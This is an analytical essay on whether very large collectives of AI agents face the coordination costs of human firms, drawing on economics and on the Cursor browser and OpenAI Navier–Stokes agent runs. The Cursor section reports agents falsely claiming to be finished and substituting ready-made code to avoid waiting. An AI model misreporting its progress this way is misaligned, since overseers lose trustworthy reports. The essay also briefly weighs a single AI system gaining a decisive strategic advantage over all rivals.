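# Diseconomies of scale and coordination costs in very large AI collectives

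## Why do organisations grow less efficient with size, and why might AI collectives differ?

A diseconomy of scale is a rise in the cost of each unit of output caused by an organisation's own size. An economy of scale is the opposite, a fall in unit cost as output grows, usually because the organisation can spread a fixed expense (a building, a machine, a design) over more units. Economists have studied both mainly in businesses, though other large organisations also have diseconomies of scale. A developer can run many copies of one AI model at once and set them to work on a common goal, but nobody yet knows whether an organisation of thousands or millions of copies would face the same limits as human organisations.

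A small example shows how the two effects combine. A workshop pays 1,000 pounds a week for its premises, however much it makes, and 10 pounds in labour and materials for each chair. Its managers also spend time coordinating people's work, and this overhead grows faster than output, costing 0.1 × Q² pounds a week when the workshop makes Q chairs. Dividing the total cost by Q gives an average cost per chair of 1,000/Q + 10 + 0.1Q pounds.

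| Chairs per week | Premises, per chair | Labour and materials, per chair | Coordination, per chair | Average cost (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 400 | 2.50 | 10 | 40 | 52.50 |

The workshop gains from growth up to 100 chairs and loses after that. Without the coordination term, the average cost would keep falling towards 10 pounds, and the largest workshop could always undersell the others. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) points out that any technology with a fixed cost and a constant cost for each further unit has this property. Economists who want to explain why many firms coexist therefore need some cost that rises with size. Most have settled on larger firms being harder to manage, but why they should be is less clear. Alfred Marshall believed the opposite,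 that management had economies of scale, and Joseph Schumpeter expected monopoly to widen the influence of better brains at the expense of worse ones.

### Coase and Kaldor on the size of firms

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, gave the question its modern form. Prices can coordinate production with nobody in charge, because they draw workers and materials to wherever these are worth most. Inside a firm, managers coordinate production by giving orders, such as telling a worker to move from one department to another. Coase asked why anyone should pay for managers when prices can coordinate production, and answered that using prices costs something too. Buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and in a long contract they cannot specify in advance everything they will need. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee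 agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

Coase then asked the opposite question, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He suggested that as a firm grows, each additional transaction may cost more to organise than the last, and the entrepreneur may begin to put people and materials to the wrong uses. Large firms may also have to pay more for their inputs, for instance because able managers would rather run a small business than a department of a big one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

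Suppose the nth transaction costs n/10 pounds to organise internally, while each market transaction costs 10 pounds. The firm will organise 100 transactions itself and buy the rest. If an invention makes internal organisation ten times cheaper, the number rises to 1,000. If the same invention also makes the market ten times cheaper, the number falls back to 100, because only the ratio of the two costs matters. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organise work at a distance, but added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it cut the cost of using the market by more.

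The rule determines the size at which a firm stops growing if its internal costs rise with size, but it does not explain why those costs rise. Rasmusen and Zenger note that Coase himself still regarded this as unexplained in 1988.

Nicholas Kaldor proposed one reason in "The Equilibrium of the Firm" (1934). He argued that a growing firm can hire more workers and rent more land, but cannot increase coordination in the same proportion. Jabbar (1977), in *Management and Returns to Scale in Agriculture*, takes up the argument by separating two parts of management: supervision, the routine work of seeing that others carry out decisions already made, and coordination, which means forming expectations, choosing plans and living with the consequences. According to *The Equilibrium of the Firm* (1967), a comment on Kaldor's essays with the same title as his article, Kaldor thought coordination limited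 a firm's size, but supervision and risk-bearing did not. The effect is like that of putting more and more labourers on one field. At first there is slack to use up, then each addition yields less, and past some point the extra labourers do harm.

On Kaldor's account, firms need coordination only because conditions change. If everyone knew the future, someone could set the plan once and leave the rest to supervisors. Coase likewise expected the costs of organising to rise with the likelihood of price changes, and also as a firm's activities became more spread out and more varied. Kaldor's limit on firm size should then be tightest in fast-changing work, which is also where a large organisation of AIs would be most valuable.

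### Where the costs come from

In *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006) ask why the largest firms have a few hundred thousand employees and not ten million or a hundred million. Using data on 784 large American manufacturers, they found that bureaucratic failure increased with size and lowered both growth and profitability. Economies of scale had the opposite effect, so size and performance showed no strong direct relation. This fits the cost curves that earlier researchers had drawn, which are flat over a wide range of output and turn upwards only at the far end. Because the data are cross-sectional, comparing different firms, they cannot settle how growth affects any one firm. The researchers measured size by number of employees, partly because they expected diseconomies to go with "human frailties".

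Some of the usual explanations do rest on frailties, and others much less so:

- An organisation has to find, test and train each new member, and its experienced members lose working time to the teaching.
- The best experts are few, so a growing organisation must ration their attention or make do with weaker ones.
- Orders lose precision on the way down a hierarchy and reports on the way up, a process that the economist Oliver Williamson modelled as loss of control.
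- The number of pairs of people who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the number of people.
- Some work consists of steps that must follow one another, and additional workers can only wait.
- Decisions slow down when information has to pass through more hands, or travel further, before anyone can act on it.
- Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances and stays with whoever is on the spot, as Friedrich Hayek stressed, so those at the centre decide without it.
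- Employees have aims of their own, and in a large group it is hard to see who is serving the common one.

### What is different about AI instances

An AI model is a large file of numbers set during training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own working memory and task. Researchers call an instance an agent when it acts over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. An AI collective is many instances working towards a common goal under some form of organisation.

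AI instances differ from human workers in several ways. A new instance immediately has exactly the same skills as the old one, and costs only the computing hardware it runs on. Instances read and write far faster than humans, and nearly everything they produce is text or data that other programs can store, search and check. They may also share a goal, since they come from the same training. But each instance acts on its own instructions and its own context, the text and data it can consider at one time, so two copies with different contexts can unintentionally work against each other. Unlike copying, speed and good records, which come with the technology, a shared goal is an assumption, and much depends on it.

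*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explores what these properties could mean for a company. Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a firm in which AIs that can do basically anything a human can do fill every job, including management. He thinks people who try to picture such a future focus on how smart a single model will be and overlook what many copies can do together.

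Patel begins with copying. Google could employ a million equivalents of its best engineers, or reproduce a whole team that had worked well. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who would review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation. This directly challenges Kaldor, because a firm could expand the factor he treated as fixed by buying more hardware. The copies could also merge what they learn. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb their experience through summaries, through the numerical representations that models use internally, or through direct edits to its weights (the numbers in the model file). Scale would let the firm use more computing power wherever judgement is most valuable, and Patel suggests that 100 billion dollars a year might be a sensible budget for the thinking at the top. Distillation would produce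 specialised copies for particular jobs, which could still share most factual knowledge because facts take little storage. Patel's last mechanism, evolution, responds to the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Patel's answer is that companies made of people cannot do this, whereas an AI firm could copy itself whole, habits included, and competition could then select among the variants.

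Patel writes that such a firm would have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and no employees working for ends other than the company's. He is 25% confident that this picture is even roughly right.

Even without miscommunication, a message may have to wait for someone to take it in. If each of a million instances sends the centre a hundred-word report every day, the centre receives 100 million words daily. Patel would give it more computing power, but if that means running the centre as many instances, those instances must reconcile their conclusions. Copying a chief executive runs into the same difficulty. Two copies of Pichai in charge of two products begin with identical judgement, which should help each predict what the other will do. But they have different information, and unless something connects them, neither has weighed its decision against the other's. Copying a coordinator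 is therefore easier than expanding coordination. In a footnote, Patel also questions unrestricted sharing of internal representations, suggesting that a narrow channel of discrete symbols may be better because it forces the sender to compress its findings into something useful.

Patel also draws on Coase, and infers from low internal communication costs that firms will probably become much larger. But as in Coase's footnote on the telephone, AI systems that cut the cost of running a department should also cut the cost of comparing suppliers and drafting contracts, and the essay gives no reason to think the first saving will be greater. Patel has a different reason for thinking a single giant firm is not inevitable. Internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that grows too large may gradually stop being guided by that measure.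 He also expects a worse conflict of interest between the AIs that run the company, which know everything about it, and the outside shareholders, who know roughly nothing.

### Vanish, shrink or remain

We can sort the costs on the list by asking whether each would vanish, shrink or remain if the workers were fast and copyable and shared one purpose. The answers help us judge whether one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to prevail over all its rivals combined. Whoever has the most hardware can turn all of it into useful work if the costs of size vanish, but if they remain, each further copy adds less and smaller rivals have a better chance of keeping up.

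Coase thought large firms might have to offer higher pay because people like being their own master. This cost clearly disappears in a collective of AI copies that lack that preference.

The incentive problem that Rasmusen and Zenger analyse is more complicated. In their model a manager sees only a team's total output, which varies partly by chance, and deters slacking by punishing the whole team when the total falls below some threshold. Suppose each member's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of one unit, and a slacker produces one unit less than the others. In a team of four, one slacker lowers the total by half of its standard deviation. In a team of 100 the drop is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the manager must either miss most slackers or punish many innocent teams. The argument applies to executives too, so a firm that tries to escape Kaldor's limit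 by putting a committee at the top faces the same problem there. Workers who truly share a purpose don't slack, so among them this problem disappears. But honest mistakes also become harder to detect in the total as a team grows, and a manager who looks only at the total can't tell which instance made one. Complete records reduce this second problem to the extent that they make it easy to check each instance's work separately.

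Cutting coordination overhead can help less than it appears to. If the chair workshop cut its overhead to a hundredth, the output with the lowest average cost would rise only tenfold, from 100 chairs a week to 1,000, and the average cost at that output would fall from 30 pounds a chair to 12. At 100,000 chairs a week, the average would rise to 110 pounds, because the reduced overhead would still grow with the square of output.

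Other costs would remain even if everyone were perfectly loyal. In *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, Geanakoplos and Milgrom assume that all managers share the same aims, an approach economists call team theory. The managers still have to coordinate because each of them makes decisions with incomplete information.

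## What have the largest teams of AI agents done so far?

During 2026, AI companies ran teams of agents large enough for some of these costs to show. In January, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents at a time to write a web browser. In September, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. This was apparently the largest team on a single task that any developer had publicly described by early December. Most public information about each project comes from the company that ran it.

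### Five ways to organise a browser project

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began the browser, FastRender, as a personal side project. He described it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and at more length in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). A browser makes a good test because public standards define what it must do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Lin first asked a single agent for a plan and kept telling it to carry on. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the whole project and announced success long before it had finished. He then started several agents by hand on separate parts. They did more work, but the results were not much better, because the agents could not communicate. He then asked whether ten times the spending on computing could produce ten times as much useful work.

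The agents in the first team had equal status and no leader. They shared one file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock allowed only one agent to change the file at a time, to stop two from claiming the same task. Lin reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of between one and three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, others changed the file without it, and further instructions did not help.

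The lock would have limited the team's output even if every agent had behaved perfectly. If a task takes ten minutes and the agent needs the lock for four of them, the team can finish at most 15 tasks an hour, whether it has three agents or 300. That is only 2.5 times the six tasks an hour that one agent finishes alone.

Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read the file freely, and the system rejected a change only if someone else had altered the file since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts, so they worked for long periods without progress. In Rasmusen and Zenger's model, workers slack to avoid effort, but Lin describes nothing to suggest that these agents did. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy. The agents shared a goal but had no division of labour, so none was responsible for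 a hard problem, and small changes were the easiest way to avoid conflict with the others.

The third design gave the agents roles. A planner laid out the approach, an executor led the work and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether another was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished. If 49 workers finish in 20 minutes and the fiftieth takes two hours, the 49 sit idle for 100 minutes. Planning everything in advance also made it hard to react to what the workers discovered, and some of them kept going in the wrong direction until the next round.

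Cursor therefore dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went, without waiting for every worker. It soon dropped the judge too. The executor then had nine jobs on Lin's list, including exploring the code, assigning tasks, reviewing and merging the results, and deciding when to stop. It began to pause at random, stopped launching new workers, did the work itself and claimed to be finished when it wasn't. This is close to the limit Kaldor described, because Cursor could add as many workers as it liked, but every decision that needed a view of the whole project still went through one agent with one context.

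The design that lasted has planners at several levels. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When it finds a part of the work that can stand alone, it creates a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part and can divide it further. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a single report on what it did, its concerns and findings, and any departures from the plan. Workers have no contact with each other, which eliminates 44,850 possible pairwise lines of communication among 300 workers.

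*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows one such team working on the code that styles web pages. After nearly 46 hours, the team had nine planners, 111 tasks under way and 232 finished. Each planner therefore had about twelve current tasks, a span of control (the number of subordinates one manager directs) that would not be unusual in a human office. Lin told Willison that most changes did not conflict with others, because the planners had divided the work into pieces that seldom overlapped.

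### What still slowed the browser team

At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour. Over one week it made 10 million tool calls with no human intervention, and it wrote more than a million lines of code. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents at once, because each ran on one large machine. Lin also gave Willison a figure of about 2,000 agents, which is the total across several machines, each running about 300 agents on its own part of the browser. The average commit rate was much lower than the peak. Even if all of the nearly 30,000 commits the project had by late January had been made in that one week, the average would have been below 180 an hour.

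An earlier version of Cursor's system had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all finished work. Cursor wanted an agent with a view of the whole project to control quality, and wanted to prevent hundreds of workers from trying to merge their changes at once. The integrator quickly became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds per commit. Cursor removed the role after finding that the workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

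Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one mistyped word could halt the whole system. If one commit in a hundred contains such a slip, a team making 1,000 commits an hour produces one every six minutes. Agents also left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Lin then let small errors through, assuming another agent would soon fix them, and reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. But the shared code usually contains some errors, so an agent has to copy it and fix them before release.

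Once Cursor had limited how much memory the agents used, the next bottleneck was the machine's disk. To test a change, an agent must compile the program, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. The browser was one large block of code, and hundreds of agents compiling it at the same time read and wrote many gigabytes a second. A later run divided the code into self-contained packages and worked several times faster. Some ordinary programming tools also use their own locks, which hardly affect one person but slow down hundreds of agents on the same machine. Giving every agent its own machine would remove much of this congestion, but Lin expects large savings from redesigning the tools.

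Poor instructions also waste more computing in a large team, because hundreds of agents following the same one use hundreds of times as much as a single agent would. Early on, Lin told the agents to implement the published standards, and they worked in depth on obscure features that few websites use. The basic design of the first version could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin attributes to his own specification. The agents did not overrule these instructions.

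The browser partly worked. Willison saw it load pages from Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub, and found them usable "if a little slow to display". JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because one agent had disabled the unfinished engine for it. The agents had also used existing software for parts, such as page layout, that a browser written from scratch should have had its own code for. One agent had added a ready-made JavaScript engine, apparently to avoid waiting for the one other agents were still building. Willison admired what one engineer had built with a swarm of agents in a few weeks, but he did not consider the browser ready for production, and Lin had never meant it to be.

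Lin writes that the system's output of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rose in proportion to its size. But his original question was about useful work, and token counts only measure how much the agents wrote. Neither of his accounts compares the same browser built by 50, 100 and 500 agents, so the project cannot show whether each agent's useful output fell as the team grew.

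### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

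OpenAI began on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones. It divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave the groups different versions of each question. For example, some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents working together had settled one of the easier problems, which concerns the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. During the run, they also replaced the model with a version that had received more training.

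The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that found the proof had received such ideas. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

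On the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. With 10,000 agents over 88 hours, each agent sent on average one message about every 20 minutes and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. The agents spent most of their effort on their own work. No agent could have kept all 2.7 million messages in its context, so most messages must have reached only a few agents, or most agents must have ignored them.

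OpenAI's account does not explain how the successful group was organised, including whether some agents planned while others carried out tasks, which agents could write to each other, and how many of the 10,000 contributed to the final proof. It also gives no result for a smaller team on the same problem. Human researchers made the largest decisions about resources by choosing which problems to drop and when to move agents between problems.

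Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing for the run cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) calculates that 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI used an unreleased model.

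The agents also had a good starting point. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build singularities from an infinite series of smooth layers. Their method did not qualify for the prize because the combined layers needed an outside force that was not smooth. Thousands of agents can probably share the work of closing one known gap more easily than the work of finding a whole strategy. Scientific American and OpenAI's own account report that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denied seeing their work.

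### One agent and one prompt

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results on open mathematical problems. The company told reporters that most came from a single agent given a single prompt (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's commercial services. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, which rules out swarms of 10,000 agents.

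| | Agents at once | Computing time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations, September | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | no separate figure |
| Navier–Stokes, September | about 10,000 | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | about 130 billion |
| Average result, October | usually 1 | equal to about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | perhaps 1 to 20 million |

The model produced results for only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. They also point out that the most striking result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, was an exception to the one-agent pattern. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours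 of computing.

The Navier–Stokes proof used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as the average October result. If each attempt by a single agent used 20 million tokens, whether or not it succeeded, the same 130 billion tokens would have been enough for 6,500 attempts. At a success rate of 9%, these would have produced about 600 results. The September run may still have been worthwhile, because mathematicians may value one famous problem above hundreds of others, and 600 more results might not have included it.

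The October release also depended on numbers, but its 4,000 problems were separate, so OpenAI could give each one its own agent, and no agent had to wait for another or reconcile its conclusions with another's. For work like this, a developer with twice the hardware can attempt twice as many problems with almost no coordination overhead, though it may run out of problems that are worth solving and that the model can solve.

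The benefit of using more agents on a single problem is much harder to judge, because one success is compatible with several explanations. Suppose that each agent, working alone, had one chance in 10,000 of finding the Navier–Stokes proof. Even without communicating, a team of 100 would then succeed about 1% of the time, a team of 1,000 nearly 10% of the time and a team of 10,000 about 63% of the time. Doubling the team to 20,000 would raise its chance only to 86%. If each agent's chance had been one in ten, 50 agents would almost certainly have been enough and the other 9,950 would have added almost nothing. It is also possible that no agent could have found the proof alone and that they had to exchange ideas.

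Comparing September with October does not show how much the number of agents contributes, because the problems were different and the model was still in training in September, so the later agents may have been more capable. To measure the effect of size, researchers need to vary the number of agents while keeping the model and the task the same.

A newer result is larger when measured by lines of code. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that on 20 November Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The length of the code doesn't show how many agents wrote it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search himself, with a crucial suggestion from Anthropic's model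 Claude late in the argument. His attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

Lean helps agents coordinate because it checks each step mechanically. Agents can combine far more pieces than any reader could take in, and nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a particular piece. The browser team used Rust, whose compiler provides a weaker check of the same kind. It caught many errors automatically, but it could not show Lin that the first version's design was a dead end.

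## What does copying save in hiring, training and turnover?

OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem within four days of starting its project. A university could not recruit 10,000 mathematicians in that time, and even if it could, it would need months to acquaint them with each other's work. To grow, a human firm has to search for candidates, choose among them, train those it hires and accept slow work until they settle in. It has to do this again to replace anyone who leaves, and it may also lose knowledge that nobody else has.

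### What a new worker costs a human firm

Germany's vocational training institute, BIBB (2026), asked 2,668 firms about the skilled worker each had most recently recruited. The average cost was €13,689. Advertising the job and choosing someone cost only €1,577. Training cost €7,643, mostly for informal instruction at work, and the newcomer's low output while settling in cost €4,468. Half the firms spent less than €5,700, so a minority of expensive hires raises the average.

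In *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018) estimated the average hiring cost in Switzerland at about 16 weeks of wages, with search accounting for 21% of it. In *Beggars cannot be choosers*, Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer found that search accounted for 16% of the cost in Germany. In all three studies, most of the cost comes after the worker accepts the job.

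Large firms pay more for each hire. BIBB found an average cost of €12,345 in firms with fewer than ten employees and €21,386 in firms with 500 or more. Informal training made up 57% of the cost in the larger firms. This looks like a diseconomy of scale, although large firms may be filling more complex or better-paid jobs. Large firms do fill jobs faster, in about ten weeks, compared with 19 for the smallest firms.

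Surveys of spending can miss part of what a firm loses when an experienced worker leaves. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examined about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in small German firms. The remaining staff earned about 0.6% more in the year after a death, which would not happen if firms could easily hire an equivalent from outside. They also became more likely to stay. From these responses, the paper estimates that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, whereas surveys typically find about one month's pay. The estimate depends on a model of how firms set wages, but it includes costs that surveys leave out, such as the cost of keeping colleagues who have become harder to do without.

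Turnover is cheaper in some jobs. In small retail sales teams, Kuhn and Yu (2021) found in *How Costly Is Turnover?* that a 10% rise in turnover cost about as much as a 0.6% rise in wages. Copying should therefore save the most where workers have rare skills or know a lot about one organisation.

### Why growing fast costs more than being large

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that managers limit how fast a firm can grow. A firm can hire able managers from outside, but not ones who already have experience of working together in that firm. New managers gain this experience by working alongside the existing ones, who then have less time to run the business and plan its expansion. Once the newcomers have settled in, they and the existing managers have time to expand the firm further. Kaldor thought the need for coordination limited a firm's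 size, whereas Penrose's limit applies to its rate of growth.

Suppose a firm has 100 experienced managers, and each new one takes up half a year of an experienced manager's time. Adding ten managers in a year uses 5% of the existing managers' time. Adding 100 uses half of it, and adding 200 leaves nobody to run the business. But if the firm reached 300 managers and then stopped growing, all 300 would be available for ordinary work.

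Later economists named this the Penrose effect. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018) describes it as a managerial constraint on growing in two consecutive periods. Data on hiring costs fit the idea. Mühlemann and Pfeifer found in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* that 1% more hires raises a firm's total hiring costs by 1.3%. If that relationship held over a wide range, hiring ten times as many people would cost about 20 times as much, or twice as much per hire. Jäger and colleagues likewise estimated that the cost of one more hire rises with the rate of hiring.

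### What copying removes and what it leaves

A developer with a trained model doesn't need to search for more workers like it. Because the copies are identical, testing one removes the risk of a bad hire, but any weakness the tests miss will be in every copy. General training becomes a fixed cost. If training a model in some speciality costs $10 million, that comes to $100,000 per copy for a developer running 100 copies and $10 per copy for one running a million. Patel infers in *What fully automated firms will look like* that firms could afford to give their AIs far deeper expertise than any employee has, including intimate knowledge of every system the company uses.

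Instances do not resign, and when one stops, its skills remain in the model file. Turnover still occurs when a developer switches to a newer model, which replaces the whole workforce. A company that rents its model can also lose every worker at once if it loses access. Anthropic's web page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an apology to customers who had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and a later notice that access was restored.

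Besides hardware, each additional copy needs permission to do its job. A program can issue permissions in seconds, but someone has to decide which instances may read customer files, change shared code or spend money. Giving every copy every permission would save that work, but then a mistake by one instance could do damage anywhere in the system. Providers also set limits. Anthropic, for example, automatically sends many requests about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and research teams have to apply for fuller access.

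The largest remaining cost is acquiring knowledge of the particular project. Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have separated general skills, useful to any employer, from skills useful in only one firm. Copying a general-purpose model supplies the general skills. Patel points out that General Motors could run AI equivalents of Tesla's engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. Lin came to a similar view while instructing the agents that built Cursor's browser. He advises treating a model as "a brilliant new hire" who knows engineering but not the company's own code and procedures, and telling it only what it cannot already know, such as how to run the project's tests.

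### The price of background reading

Suppose a million instances each need to read 200,000 tokens of background, roughly the length of two novels, before they start work. Together they would read 200 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the reading would cost $1.6 million, or $1.60 per instance.

Most of that computation repeats earlier work. When a model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, and these depend only on the text up to that point. The provider can store these numbers and reuse them for any later request that begins with exactly the same text. Providers call this prompt caching and charge less for the stored part.

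| Model | Price per million tokens, new | Price per million tokens, stored | A million instances, new | A million instances, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $1.6 million | $40,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $2 million | $200,000 |

Storing the text the first time costs more than reading it normally. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a surcharge of 25% to 100% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. At the same ratios, storing the 200,000 tokens for Fable 5.2 would cost between $2 and $3.20. Storing them again a thousand times, because the stored copy expired or because many data centres each needed their own, would add only a few thousand dollars. Longer texts can cost disproportionately more. OpenAI's developer guide, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists double rates for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, so expanding the background from 200,000 to 300,000 tokens would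 triple the bill.

Four cents per instance is tiny next to €13,689, but the charge recurs because an agent acts in many steps and the model normally needs the background again at each one. Over 100 steps, the stored text costs $4 per instance. One such task every working day would bring the cost of an instance's background to about $1,000 a year, while the German firm pays for its new worker's induction once. Four cents also buys 1,000 tokens of Fable 5.2's own writing, so if an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step, its background costs as much as its writing.

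Developers can cut this cost by giving each worker less to read, as Lin did by keeping Cursor's workers unaware of the larger system. If a worker needs 10,000 tokens of background instead of 200,000, its reading costs a twentieth as much. The planner that writes the task must still understand how the task fits into the project, and if the planner leaves out something important, the worker may not notice.

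Changes to the project also reduce the savings. If someone alters a sentence near the beginning of the shared background, the stored numbers for everything after it become invalid. Developers can limit this by putting stable material first and recent news last, but somebody still has to keep the text correct. A fast-changing project needs more of this work, just as Kaldor expected change to require more coordination.

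### Does every copy stay a newcomer?

Human employees become more useful as they learn which shortcuts fail and whom to ask. An AI instance may forget all of this when its task ends, because its experience exists only in its context. *Metis* (2026) treats this as a basic obstacle to improvement, since agents repeat work they have already done, which raises costs and lowers their success rate. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and that they repeat mistakes and have trouble with outdated or conflicting information. If so, a million copies might remain like very capable new hires, however long they are deployed.

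The usual remedy is to have agents write down what they learn and give the notes to later instances. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested one version of this. They had an agent extract one to three short lessons from each of its past attempts at a task, then merged similar lessons into a smaller set of guidelines. Many of the agent's failures were procedural, such as reading only part of a long list of results or confusing two people or objects. With all 191 guidelines, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. The notes also made it more consistent, as the share of scenarios in which it completed every variant of a task rose by 16.1 points. The best number of guidelines differed from model to model.

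*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a larger gain from notes based on feedback. Agents recorded whether their answers had been right and any later corrections, while the model stayed unchanged. On a single attempt, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with these notes as with a fixed library of documents, and the agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. The notes also remained useful when researchers passed them from one model to another, in either direction. A company that switches to a new model may therefore keep much of what the old one learned, which German firms often cannot do when a skilled worker dies. But the method requires a way to judge the answers, and in strategic work it may take years to find out whether an answer was right.

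*REM* (2026) found that coding agents rarely perform better as they accumulate experience. Neither complete logs of earlier runs nor summaries given at the start helped agents solve more problems, even when an oracle picked the right record. Recalling a relevant experience during a task, when the agent's situation called for it, raised the success rate and cut costs by 17%. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines the related risk that agents reproduce errors from the records they receive. Induction for AI instances may therefore have to continue throughout a task, with relevant notes supplied at the steps where they are needed.

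Written memories also need maintenance. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that free-form notes become stale, repetitive and inconsistent as they accumulate, and that large collections are hard to check. It proposes storing experience partly as code that a computer can run. According to *Metis*, code saves more effort when an agent reuses it, but text takes less effort to produce and transfers more reliably to unfamiliar tasks. At Cursor, Lin told agents to keep rewriting their working notes instead of adding to the end, and had them summarise their work whenever they neared their context limit.

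This maintenance becomes harder as a collective grows. If a million instances each finish one task a day and write two 30-token lessons, they produce 60 million tokens of lessons daily, nearly 60 times what GPT-6 Astra can process at once. Other instances have to merge these lessons, resolve contradictions and decide which instances need which ones. The collective could also train the lessons into the model.

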